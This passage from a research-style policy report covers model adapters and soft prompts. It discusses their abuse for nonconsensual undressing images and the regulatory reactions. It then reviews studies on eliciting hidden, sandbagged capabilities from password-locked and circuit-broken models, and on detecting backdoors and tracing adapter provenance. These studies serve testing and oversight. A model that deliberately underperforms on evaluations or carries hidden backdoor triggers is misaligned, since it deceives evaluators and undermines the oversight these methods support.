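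People had downloaded the "Celebrity" models nearly 15 million times by the end of 2024, but there is no comparable count of victims or of pictures made. Deleting a model from a website doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

### Editing tools that need no adapter

Newer image-editing models have also made adapters less necessary for this kind of abuse. The user supplies a photograph, so the model doesn't need to have learned what the person looks like. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report from the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) tested the models behind Hugging Face's most prominent image-editing demos. Seven of the nine undressed an AI-generated person after a single plain request. The researchers also used a language model to check the code of popular demos for safeguards and found that only 3 percent of them screened the images they produced.

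Bouchaud and Semenzin set up editing demos to find out what people ask for. The demos recorded requests and always returned an error message. In a week they received 1,081 different requests, of which 73 percent were sexual. Most of the sexual requests sought to undress or sexualise the person in the photograph, and 6.7 percent targeted a minor. Recognisable people appeared in only 3.6 percent of all requests. These figures come from a few demos, and one person may have sent many requests, so they don't describe Hugging Face's users in general. But they suggest that most people targeted this way are unknown to the public, and that banning adapters of celebrities would do little to protect them.

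Authorities reacted within days. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children referred the matter to the European Commission, the French police's reporting service and the media regulator. On July 30, Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, raised the findings in a letter to Hugging Face's chief executive (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). In September, the British regulator Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

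An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect on December 2, 2026, but it is still unclear who will enforce it (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*). *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes the worry that a ban aimed at apps will miss tools that people can use directly on a hosting site.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

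By July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 2.9 million models, including language models, image models, adapters and compressed copies. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) is the most detailed study of how these models are related. It covers all 1.86 million models on the site at the time.

The researchers built family trees from tags that link a model to its parent and show whether it is a fine-tuned version, an adapter, a merger of several models or a compressed copy. IBM's language model Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants. Of its 18 direct children, five were fine-tuned versions and the rest were compressed copies. Only two of the 18 had children, but the tree reached five generations. A version of Flux, an image model, had the most direct children on the site.

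A third of the models, about 610,000, had no model card, the page where a developer describes a model and its uses. A missing card doesn't mean a model's origin is unknown, because uploaders can tag a parent model without writing a card, and a card may not mention the parent. The accuracy of the tags also depends on the people who fill them in. Origins were better documented among the image models that Wang and colleagues classed as harmful, 92 percent of which named their base model. Their makers had a practical reason to name it, because people need to know which model an adapter fits before they can use it.

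Laufer and colleagues found that model cards also tend to become shorter from parent model to child, and to rely more on templates and automatic text. Licences tend to become more permissive, sometimes contrary to the original model's terms. This weakens the law firm Orrick's suggestion that a developer could use its licence to make modifiers report their changes, because after a few generations the licence shown on a model may no longer mention that duty.

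Merging adapters into a full model makes them harder to count. The makers of 63 of the harmful image models said they had done this, and others may have merged adapters without saying so.

### Ordinary and commercial use

Businesses use adapters too, for jobs such as Baseten's clinical notes or personalising a phone's language model. Some providers sell adapter training as a service.

Abuse is better documented publicly than these uses, because researchers looked for abuse and companies have little reason to publish their adapters. So the share of harmful files on Civitai can't be applied to adapters in general.

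Wang and colleagues checked two companies that run image models for customers over the internet and found 3,930 of the harmful models on offer. One company offered all but two of them. Customers can use these models without downloading anything. Neither company publishes usage figures, so outsiders don't know how often customers use them. Wang and colleagues also found 1,102 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used at least one of the harmful models. Only 15 of the projects were designed for harmful services. The others included general image software, training tools and research.

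Other people sell directly to users. One group of 668 models across three sites linked to the same price list for custom adapters and a record of 914 completed orders. Another group of 40 advertised a service that creates social media accounts in bulk. File hosts and payment companies could look for such shared links and contact details, which are easier to spot than the purpose of a single file.

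### From likeness to expert skills

Image add-ons mostly supply a likeness or a style, and the base models could usually produce the rest already. Wang and colleagues tested 170 of the harmful modified models and 18 of their base models on the same harmful requests, and had another AI model score the pictures for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The base models averaged 3.07. The modified models averaged 3.42 on the kind of content they were made for, or 3.49 with the special words their makers recommended. The difference is modest, but the test used general requests, so it didn't measure how well an add-on reproduces a particular person.

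The base model probably never learned a private person's face, so an adapter that reproduces one has to contain new information. Thousands of hobbyists have made such adapters, which shows that people will add missing information to a model when it is easy to get and they want the result. Expert knowledge of biology is harder to get, and even the safe substitute that O'Brien and colleagues used was expensive to make. Success is also harder to judge, because a novice can't tell whether a laboratory procedure would work, while anyone can see whether a portrait looks right. Computer hacking is in between, since an attacker can often test a program by running it.

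Demand differs too, because millions of downloads reflect how many people want sexual images, and far fewer want to make a biological weapon. But one successful attempt to make a weapon could do much more damage than one image, so a low download count would not be very reassuring.

None of these studies documents an add-on to a language model contributing to serious harm, but none of them set out to find such a case. The closest is a role-play chat program that Wang and colleagues found on GitHub. It paired one of the harmful image models with a language model whose safeguards someone had removed, and its characters included a girl described as 17. Wang and colleagues warn that the program could produce sexual material involving minors, but don't report anyone using it that way. The program's language model was also a modified full model, so there was no separate add-on file that a host could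 have found and removed.

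## Can testing the base model cover what is added later?

A developer can often find abilities that prompting misses by fine-tuning its own model before release, sometimes on a single worked example. This is the main reply to the worry about add-ons. Small files can hold little information, which suggests that they mostly unlock abilities the base model already has. If so, the developer can train such files first and judge the model by its score with them. A regulator could then ignore most later adapters, because the tests would already have covered what they do. This reply works well for abilities that a model has but doesn't show, provided that somebody runs the tests.

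### Why prompts give only a lower bound

Elicitation is the testers' term for trying to bring out a model's best performance. If the best of 200 prompts scores 40 percent, the model can score at least 40 percent, but the next prompt might score 70. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, therefore distinguish between exhibiting a capability, which depends on the prompt, and possessing it, which means that some reasonable prompt would bring it out. Showing that a model lacks a capability is hard because nobody can try every prompt. Small details in a prompt can matter. The paper cites an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

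Fine-tuning finds a model's abilities more efficiently than trying prompts one by one, because training moves the model directly towards good answers. It can also teach the model something new, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that the ability was there before. This hardly matters to a tester concerned about add-ons, since an outsider could teach the model the same thing.

The score after training is still a lower bound, because someone with better data or settings might get a higher one. Some researchers say that tests that alter a model's weights or activations give upper-bound estimates, but that is true only if no outsider can get a higher score than the tester.

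### Models with a hidden skill

Testers can't easily check their methods on an ordinary model, because they don't know its true ability. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by building models whose ability they did know. They trained each model on two kinds of example:

question with a password → answer from a strong model

question without the password → answer from a much weaker model

The finished model performs well only when the password is in the prompt. A tester who doesn't have the password then tries to recover the skill, and the result is

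share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden skill. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a single letter carries much less information than a full solution. Training on one subject often unlocked others too, even when a different password protected each one.

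The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that model but often scored far below what it achieved with the password. This is a problem for any ability that exceeds what the available experts can demonstrate.

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score answers, and it recovered most of the skill in programming and criticising code. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model that rarely solved a problem, so training had few successes to reinforce.

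A password lock is also simpler than many of the ways an ability might stay hidden. In a test with very small models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked later.

### Harder locks and newer methods

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning on password-locked models. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden skills but steering failed, and only fine-tuning worked for programming. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test.

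Le and colleagues then showed that the failure came from the way of steering. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they set the activation's position along a direction v to the value t\* that it has when the model answers honestly:

h′ = h − (h · v)v + t\*v

The middle term removes the activation's current position along v, and the last term adds the honest one. This works better than just adding a vector because the lock behaves like a switch. In the model examined most closely, accuracy stayed low until the position had moved about 60 percent of the way to the honest value and then rose sharply, so adding a vector that is slightly too weak does almost nothing.

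The table shows the share of the hidden skill that each method recovered in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The last column covers a model with a second lock, circuit breaking, which here scrambles the activations whenever the password is missing.

| Method | Eleven password-locked models | Model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 90 to 103% | At most 19% |
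| Setting the position to its honest value | 94 to 101% | −11% |
| Setting the position to zero | 6 to 101% | At most 19% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 0 to 3% | Not given |

The last column is the important one for a developer who wants to rely on such tests. The model still had the skill, since accuracy with the password stayed within 4 points of the original level, and removing the scrambling adapter brought back the simpler lock. Yet a tester with only these methods would have concluded that the model could barely do the task.

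The new steering method also needs a few recordings of the model answering honestly, which a real tester may not be able to get. Le and colleagues usually got them by using the password. Without the password, they recovered only about 28 percent of the hidden skill on questions about hazardous knowledge.

Fine-tuning looks less dependable in another comparison. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on the models released with *The Elicitation Game*. The table gives accuracy in percent for two password-locked models and their circuit-broken counterparts.

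| Method | Locked, pretrained | Locked, assistant | Circuit-broken, pretrained | Circuit-broken, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Supplying the start of the answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| LoRA adapter | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Small trained change to selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

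On the password-locked models, both kinds of prompt beat both ordinary kinds of fine-tuning, most likely because of the training data. Niyigaba and colleagues drew their demonstrations from a general-knowledge test and mention using as few as four or sixteen, while Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. With so few examples, fine-tuning results also varied widely from run to run.

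The last row is in effect a very small add-on, and it did much better than full fine-tuning on three of the four models. Testers therefore can't assume that training every weight will reveal everything a smaller add-on could. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes another new method that unlocks hidden skills with a set of rank-1 adapters, but it wasn't tested on circuit-broken models.

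In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested elicitation under more realistic conditions. One team prepared five models, two of which hid a skill, and another team had to identify those two. Using prompts, transcripts and the models' activations, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. Once it could train the models, it classified two correctly.

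Training was much better at recovering skills than at identifying which models were sandbagging. Training on one correct demonstration of the test task brought both sandbagging models up to full performance, but it sometimes improved other models too, making them look as if they had been sandbagging. A developer who wants to know how capable a model could become can accept such false alarms, because an outsider could make the same improvement. Training on tasks other than the test task failed. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons.

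### The shortest soft prompt as a measure of distance

These experiments measure how much of a skill a tester can recover. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes also measuring how much it takes to bring the skill out. He defines the distance between a model and a behaviour as the number of vectors in the shortest soft prompt that produces it:

C(M, D, T) = the smallest n for which L(M, D, n) ≤ T

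M is the model, D is the set of examples, and L is the model's average error on them with a trained soft prompt of n vectors. T is the largest error that still counts as success. The more vectors a behaviour needs, from one to hundreds, the harder it is to reach. Nordby prefers soft prompts to LoRA because they don't change the model's internal workings, so they are less likely to add an ability the model didn't have.

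He tried this on Pythia models with 70 million to 410 million weights. In the simplest task, the soft prompt had to make the model repeat a fixed string over and over. The table gives the error for strings of one and nine tokens.

| Vectors in the soft prompt | One token, 70M model | One token, 410M model | Nine tokens, 70M model | Nine tokens, 410M model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 13.3 | 15.5 |
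| 1 | 1.81 | 0.158 | 6.42 | 2.82 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 0.0003 | 2.37 | 1.82 |
| 16 | 0.0002 | 0 | 1.16 | 0.557 |
| 64 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.0023 |

An error of 1.81 means the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 16 percent, and an error of 0.158 means about 85 percent. A single vector was therefore almost enough for the larger model but not for the smaller one. If T is 0.01, repeating one token takes two to four vectors in both models, and repeating nine tokens probably takes 17 to 64.

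For chess, the 70-million-weight model needed a much longer soft prompt, and it kept improving until the prompt had about 512 vectors. Even in the best result, a model with 160 million weights struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suggests that these models may have no real ability to play chess, and that the long prompts mostly improved surface features such as the notation.

The repetition results also show how rough the measure is. With 64 vectors, the 410-million-weight model had a larger error on a five-token string (0.0236) than on the nine-token one. At the same threshold, the shorter string would count as further away, which makes little sense. Nordby blames unstable training, and he lacked the resources to train most of his soft prompts until they stopped improving. Comparing models is also difficult because larger models usually have wider vectors, and a wider vector can carry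 more information.

With more computation, a developer could calculate such distances for dangerous tasks and track them from one model to the next. A short distance would be a clear warning, but a long one would be weak reassurance because outsiders can use adapters as well as soft prompts. Le and colleagues also trained a soft prompt on their circuit-broken model and recovered at most 2 percent of a skill the model still had. By Nordby's measure, that skill would have looked very distant, even though anyone with the password could use it.

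### Worst-case fine-tuning before an open release

OpenAI applied the idea to a real release in August 2025. Before publishing the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b, it trained private versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assume a skilled group of attackers that can collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on chip time, but can't build such a model from scratch. At Heim and Koessler's prices, one million dollars would pay for about 60,000 runs like the one for the 26-byte update. OpenAI also used its own best reinforcement learning methods, which few outsiders could match at the time.

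The specially trained versions improved substantially in biology and hardly at all in cybersecurity. Overall they performed below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model didn't reach that level in either field. Compared with other open-weight models, it offered at most a small increase in biological capability. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

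This is good evidence about large adapters and full fine-tuning as of August 2025, since OpenAI assumed far more compute than most makers of add-ons would use. The evidence about data is weaker. Wallace and colleagues say their training sets were fairly small and covered the relevant skills incompletely, their tools were simple, and further pretraining on specialist documents might have added more capability. They also didn't give the competing open models the same special training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do.

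They also raise a problem with such comparisons. If each developer shows only that its model is slightly more capable than what is already available, open models can gradually reach a dangerous level without any single release looking decisive.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release and says that tests that only compare inputs with outputs give a lower bound. Later training can also weaken a model's safeguards, so the framework recommends that developers test them against fine-tuning, steering, merging and other changes.

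### What the European code requires

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) makes much of this a commitment for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may show compliance with the AI Act in other ways.

A signatory must use state-of-the-art elicitation and minimise the risk that a model underperforms during evaluation, whether through poor testing or deception. The code lists fine-tuning as an example of a suitable method but doesn't require it for every model. It does require testers to match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. Those people can train adapters for an open-weight model, so testing it only with prompts would be hard to defend.

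Testers must also have suitable access, which can include a model's activations, the gradients needed for training, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the code, 20 business days is long enough for most evaluations. Providers must normally bring in independent evaluators as well.

One exemption from outside evaluation could miss differences in what add-ons can unlock. A provider doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to an earlier one that has already passed the process. To show this, the provider compares the models' scores on quick benchmarks and checks for other known differences that would increase the risk. But two models can score the same with ordinary prompts and very differently after fine-tuning, and the provider may not know this unless it has fine-tuned both.

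### Models that nobody has to test

Qwen2.5-7B is well below the European threshold for systemic risk, so unless the Commission designated the model, Qwen would have no duty under European law to look for what an adapter could unlock. The American state laws don't cover the model either. The reply therefore works best for the largest models, but many add-ons are for small models that people can run and train on their own hardware.

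Other developers may test voluntarily, but outsiders often can't judge how well they did it. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of a counterterrorism centre at the US military academy West Point, developers measure safety privately, against their own standards, and needn't publish the results. This is true of most developers of small open models, though it overstates the case for the few companies that must now publish safety frameworks under California's law.

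### Matching outsiders' effort and data

A company that tests its model has one team and a deadline, while the people who later download the model can together make many more attempts. Suppose each serious attempt at an add-on has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a much better method. A company that makes 20 attempts has a 2 percent chance of finding one, while outsiders who make 2,000 attempts between them have an 86 percent chance. Real attempts aren't independent, and a laboratory's are usually better than a hobbyist's, but outsiders still get some advantage from their numbers.

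Data is probably the larger gap. One demonstration can be enough to unlock a skill, but an adapter that supplies missing facts is limited by the facts its maker has. A company testing for biological risk may not have a specialist laboratory's unpublished results. Developers can share the cost of specialist datasets or let a government institute hold them, but they can't prepare for all the private knowledge that somebody might later train into a model. Testing with fine-tuning alone also misses improvements made outside the model, such as better tools.

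### After a release that nobody can undo

Methods also improve after a model is released. *The Elicitation Game* reported in 2025 that steering failed. In 2026 Le and colleagues used their version of steering on two of the same released models and recovered 94 and 99 percent of the hidden skill. A tester relying on steering in 2025 would have badly underestimated both models, though proper fine-tuning would probably have revealed the skill. Later methods therefore matter most where the best method available at release has failed, as fine-tuning largely did on Le and colleagues' circuit-broken model.

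Training data also improves after the developer runs its tests, because outsiders can collect demonstrations from newer models. Weak demonstrations limited what Greenblatt and colleagues could recover, so better ones may bring out more capability from an old model.

A company that runs its model only on its own servers can repeat the tests, add safeguards or withdraw the model. The European code requires signatories to update their risk reports if testing methods improve so much that the original assessment no longer holds. For their most capable models, they must also usually update the reports every six months. But with open weights, a new report doesn't affect the copies people already have. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that every step before release is more important because the release can't be undone.

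A developer can allow for later progress by releasing weights only when the model's best score after fine-tuning is well below the level the developer considers dangerous. The right margin depends on how much future methods and data will raise that score, which no test before release can measure.

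## Can the files be traced or inspected?

An overseer who holds an adapter and its base model can usually confirm that the two belong together, and can often find out what topic the maker trained it on. It is much harder to tell what an unfamiliar adapter will enable the model to do. Every method requires the file, or at least access to a model that uses it.

### What makers declare

Most of the information a hosting site has about a file's origin comes from its uploader. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the records of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face. Only 29.6 percent of the records listed a base model, and 7.1 percent listed a training dataset. Models trained from scratch have no base model, but they all have training data. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96 percent had at least one critical field missing or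 wrong. That figure includes blank fields, so it doesn't show how often people misstate a model's origin.

A bill of materials lists such information in a form that software can read. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, including 20 points that every model got for basic fields such as a serial number. About 73 percent of the lists included a licence and 39 percent included a dataset. The part covering matters such as training data and known limitations was less than 20 percent complete on average. The study covered only models with more than 100 downloads, about 3 percent of the site, so it would leave out most new or specialised add-ons. The score also counts a field as complete even if its entry is false.

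Simple checks can catch some errors. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) found a public adapter whose configuration file named Llama 3 as its base model, while its web page described it as compatible with Llama 3.1. Another adapter changed its model so little that no benchmark score moved by half a percentage point. But *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) found that publishers and users on Hugging Face rarely trace a model's ancestry. They rely on metadata and reputation to verify a base model, not technical inspection.

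Digital signatures show whether a file has changed since someone signed it. Signing software computes a hash, a short number that depends on every byte of the file, and the maker signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature and compare the signed hash with the hash of the file they received. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes this as confirming that users have exactly the model its creators intended.

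The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) released a common specification for signing models in June 2025. OpenSSF says it works with files of any format or size and accepts several kinds of key, including certificates that makers issue to themselves. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the specification, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes how signing could lead to tamper-proof records of a model's metadata.

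Google (2023) acknowledged that a signature can't resolve every question about a model. A maker can sign a dangerous adapter, and can avoid revealing their identity by issuing their own certificate. Signatures protect people who want a genuine file from a known maker, but someone looking for a harmful adapter has little reason to reject an unsigned one.

### Testing where a model or adapter came from

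If the records are missing, an investigator can compare how two models behave. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same T random prompts to a suspect model and its possible parent, then calculate

μ = (number of prompts with the same next token) / T

Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the test checks whether μ is significantly higher than the suspect's agreement with each of several unrelated models. The researchers tried it on more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion weights. It found 80 to 90 percent of the true parent-child pairs, and 90 to 95 percent of the pairs it flagged were correct.

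A different prompt format can make this comparison unreliable. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions instead, and keeps only those where the parent model reliably gives an unusual wrong answer. Unrelated models often agree on correct answers but seldom make the same odd mistake. On 40 such questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same answer as the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B 39 times, while the separately trained Qwen3-1.7B did so only 10 times.

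Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on 770 pairs of models, allowing each to wrongly flag 1 percent of unrelated pairs. Stemma detected 87.8 percent of related pairs, while the test by Nikolić and colleagues detected 19.4 percent. Much of the difference arose because pretrained checkpoints received plain text and assistants received chat-formatted prompts. When every model received plain text, Stemma detected 89.8 percent and the best older method detected 81.6 percent.

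A false-alarm rate of 1 percent is still high for a large hosting site. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 models on a site derive from a model its developer has withdrawn. Stemma would find about 88 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. Zhang and colleagues warn against using the score as the only basis for enforcement. Neither they nor Nikolić and colleagues tested models whose owners were trying to evade detection.

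These tests identify a model's family, but they don't show whether it has an add-on, since the unmodified model also passes. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (Cheung, Dantam and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that can show this for image services. It distinguishes a standard model, the same model with a LoRA adapter, and a model from another family, using only the pictures they generate. The test estimates how many independent ways the pictures vary, and doesn't need a list of known adapters.

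Someone who has the adapter file can compare its weights directly. Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, list all the numbers in an adapter's change BA as one long vector τ and measure how closely two such vectors point in the same direction:

cosine = (τ₁ · τ₂) / (‖τ₁‖ ‖τ₂‖)

A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. Researchers trained 168 adapters for seven image models with the same architecture.

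| Two separately trained adapters | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Same base model, same task | 0.424 |
| Same base model, different task | 0.014 |
| Different base model, same task | 0.0002 |

In one study, researchers identified an adapter's base model by choosing the model whose known adapters were, on average, most similar to the adapter. This method was right for all 168 adapters, even when the known adapters came from other tasks. In that case, the simpler method of comparing the sizes of the weight changes was right for only 26 percent. The study didn't cover language models or deliberately disguised adapters.

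Finding a particular adapter inside a merged one is harder. Kawamoto and colleagues added together two, four or seven adapters, compressed the result, and searched it for an adapter they had on file. They could always distinguish merges that contained the adapter from merges that simply lacked it. But when they replaced it with another adapter trained separately for the same model and task, the best method detected only 52 percent of the merges that contained the original, at a threshold meant to give 5 percent false alarms. They also combined adapters made for different base models, which overlap very little, so merges for a single model should be harder to untangle.

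This weakness matters most to anyone trying to prove copying. It could help with safety checks, because a retrained version of a known dangerous adapter would probably resemble the original. Harmless adapters for the same task would resemble it too, so someone would still have to test each match.

### Reading an adapter's purpose from its weights

Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, trained a network to predict what an adapter does without running its base model. Adapter files with completely different numbers can have exactly the same effect, because for any invertible r × r matrix G,

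BA = (BG)(G⁻¹A)

W2T therefore first uses singular value decomposition to rewrite each change in a standard form, so that equivalent files look alike. The researchers trained it on adapters with known properties and tested it on others from the same collection. In the table, a score of 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is a perfect ranking.

| Each adapter's training data | Number of adapters | Predicted property | Score |
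|---|---|---|---|
| 21 pictures of one person | 10,177 | Facial features and accessories | 89.6 |
| One picture of a bird | 11,788 | The bird's features | 73.7 |
| One short text | 20,000 | Emotions in the text | 61.3 |

Han and colleagues also predicted how well 10,000 adapters would answer a set of school science questions, with an average error of about a third of a percentage point. Such predictions are close to what a regulator would want, but every adapter had been trained on those same questions.

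Performance was uneven on other tasks. The researchers used the network trained on science adapters to search a pool of 1,296 adapters for ones with the same purpose as a sample adapter. On a scale where 100 is a perfect search, it scored 99 for a related set of science questions, 88 for programming, 51 for yes-or-no questions and 25 for GSM8K mathematics, where comparing the raw weights scored 33. An overseer looking for rare, dangerous skills would also have few labelled adapters to learn from. *Adapters as Data* (2026) likewise describes an adapter's behaviour as hard to predict before someone runs it.

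Researchers have also looked for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret phrase in the prompt activates. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple classifier trained on 20 statistics from each adapter, using poisoned and clean examples. The classifier sorted all the test adapters correctly for three families of language model.

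*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) reports a very different result from a method that was not trained on known backdoors. Bulut's software lists the words that a change in the weights affects most, and a language model reads the list along with a description of what the change is supposed to do. He tested the method on versions of a 270-million-weight model. Most of the backdoors made the model write code that contacted the wrong internet address.

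| What Bulut tested | Flagged as suspicious |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, main backdoor | 40 of 47 |
| Full fine-tuning, no backdoor | 7 of 320 |
| Full fine-tuning, one character of the address changed | 0 of 12 |
| Full fine-tuning, harmful changes proposed by another AI model | 2 of 16 |
| LoRA adapters, main backdoor | 0 of 48 |

The two studies used different models and attacks, but the training examples probably explain much of the difference in results. A classifier can learn to recognize one method of poisoning adapters and still miss others. Bulut got much better results by running the model and giving the reader the words that became more likely on six example tasks. The reader then flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters, and the comparison took only twelve runs of the model.

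Detection also depended on the description of the intended change. When that description allowed the new address, the reader flagged only 1 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models with the main backdoor. Inspection therefore works better when an overseer can compare the file with an honest statement of its purpose.

### Comparing a model with and without the add-on

An overseer who can run both versions can look at the activations as well as the answers. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues gave an original model and its fine-tuned version 10,000 unrelated texts. At a middle layer, they calculated

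δ = average h after fine-tuning − average h before

for each of the first five tokens. They translated δ into words, and also used it as a steering vector to exaggerate the effect of the training. An AI agent then used this evidence to guess what the training had been for.

Researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The makers had taught them false facts, bad advice, a word game or a preference for cats. An agent with activation data identified the broad purpose of 91 percent of the models after asking each one up to five questions. An agent without that data identified 39 percent, though it could ask 50 questions. The model with the cat preference had trained only on lists of numbers, so someone reading its training data would have found nothing about cats, but its activations revealed the preference.

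The traces are easy to weaken. They arise mainly because all the training examples share a topic, so the model learns to represent that topic all the time. Adding a tenth as much unrelated text reduced the traces considerably, and when the amounts were equal, the agents on average could identify no more than the general topic. The extra text also made the models, especially a small Llama model, learn the false facts less well. Still, doubling the training text for a small adapter would take very little extra compute. Broad training, such as turning a pretrained checkpoint into a chat assistant, left little or no trace even without added text.

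None of the 33 models was trained to improve at a skill. The method might show that an adapter concerns mathematics or chemistry, but measuring the gain would still require testing the model. A steering vector file already contains the difference at the layer where the software adds it, so a comparison would reveal less. People can have this difference and still not understand how it works, as with the vectors that improve mathematics from the middle layers.

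Other methods need less access to the model's internals. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores two models give to possible next tokens. This method found more than a third of the biases planted in test models without looking for them specifically. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model asked to describe the differences between two models did about as well as a method based on internal features. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents an adapter trained to make a fine-tuned model describe how fine-tuning changed it, but tests it in only two proof-of-concept settings.

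### What a list of fingerprints would miss

A regulator could keep hashes of known dangerous files and ask hosts to block matching files, but this would catch little besides exact copies. Changing the last bit of any number in the 26-byte update alters that number by less than 1 percent but produces a new hash. Changing or keeping the last bit of each of the 13 numbers gives 8,192 files, including the original, that would probably behave almost identically. An ordinary LoRA adapter stores two matrices, B and A, whose product determines its effect. Anyone can replace them with BG and G⁻¹A, where G is an invertible matrix, to get a new file with the same effect.

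Merging an adapter into the base model also removes the original file. An overseer who knows the base model can subtract its weights from the merged model's and recover BA, apart from rounding errors. Compressing the merged model or training it further makes this harder. Someone with the original training data can also make a new adapter from scratch. Comparing directions, as Kawamoto and colleagues do, should still identify an adapter after small edits and might identify some retrained ones, but a list of hashes probably won't do either.

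### Where someone could check

A company that trains adapters for customers receives the examples or the scoring program, produces the file and has an account to bill, so it can screen the data, run the finished model and keep a record of both. The compute laws don't require any of this for a small adapter on an ordinary open-weight model. Screening can miss changes to a model because the training data may look harmless. The cat-loving model was trained on lists of numbers, and innocent mathematics problems can improve a general skill. Screening the data is also the most intrusive check. Baseten's customers train on clinical notes, and a reviewer who reads them may see details about patients. Testing the finished model exposes less, although the model may still repeat private text. Checks might also make a hospital or small company wait for approval or explain legitimate work on a sensitive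 subject.

A cloud company that only rents out chips knows which account rented which hardware and for how long. That is enough to notice a very large training run, but the run for the 26-byte update would look like any other small job. To find such runs, the company would have to inspect what customers do on their rented machines, which would expose trade secrets and personal data from a huge number of ordinary projects. Inspection would also miss people who train on a suitable processor of their own.

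Public repositories hold the files, the uploaders' accounts and whatever the uploaders declare. They could refuse adapters that don't name a base model, check that the weights fit the named model, and compare new files with known harmful ones. These checks take few resources and don't require anyone's training data. But Hugging Face still relies heavily on user reports to find harmful files. Requiring verified identities or safety tests for every upload would burden students and hobbyists much more. Scanning weights also puts privacy at risk, since Han and colleagues could read facial features from adapters made from pictures of individual people.

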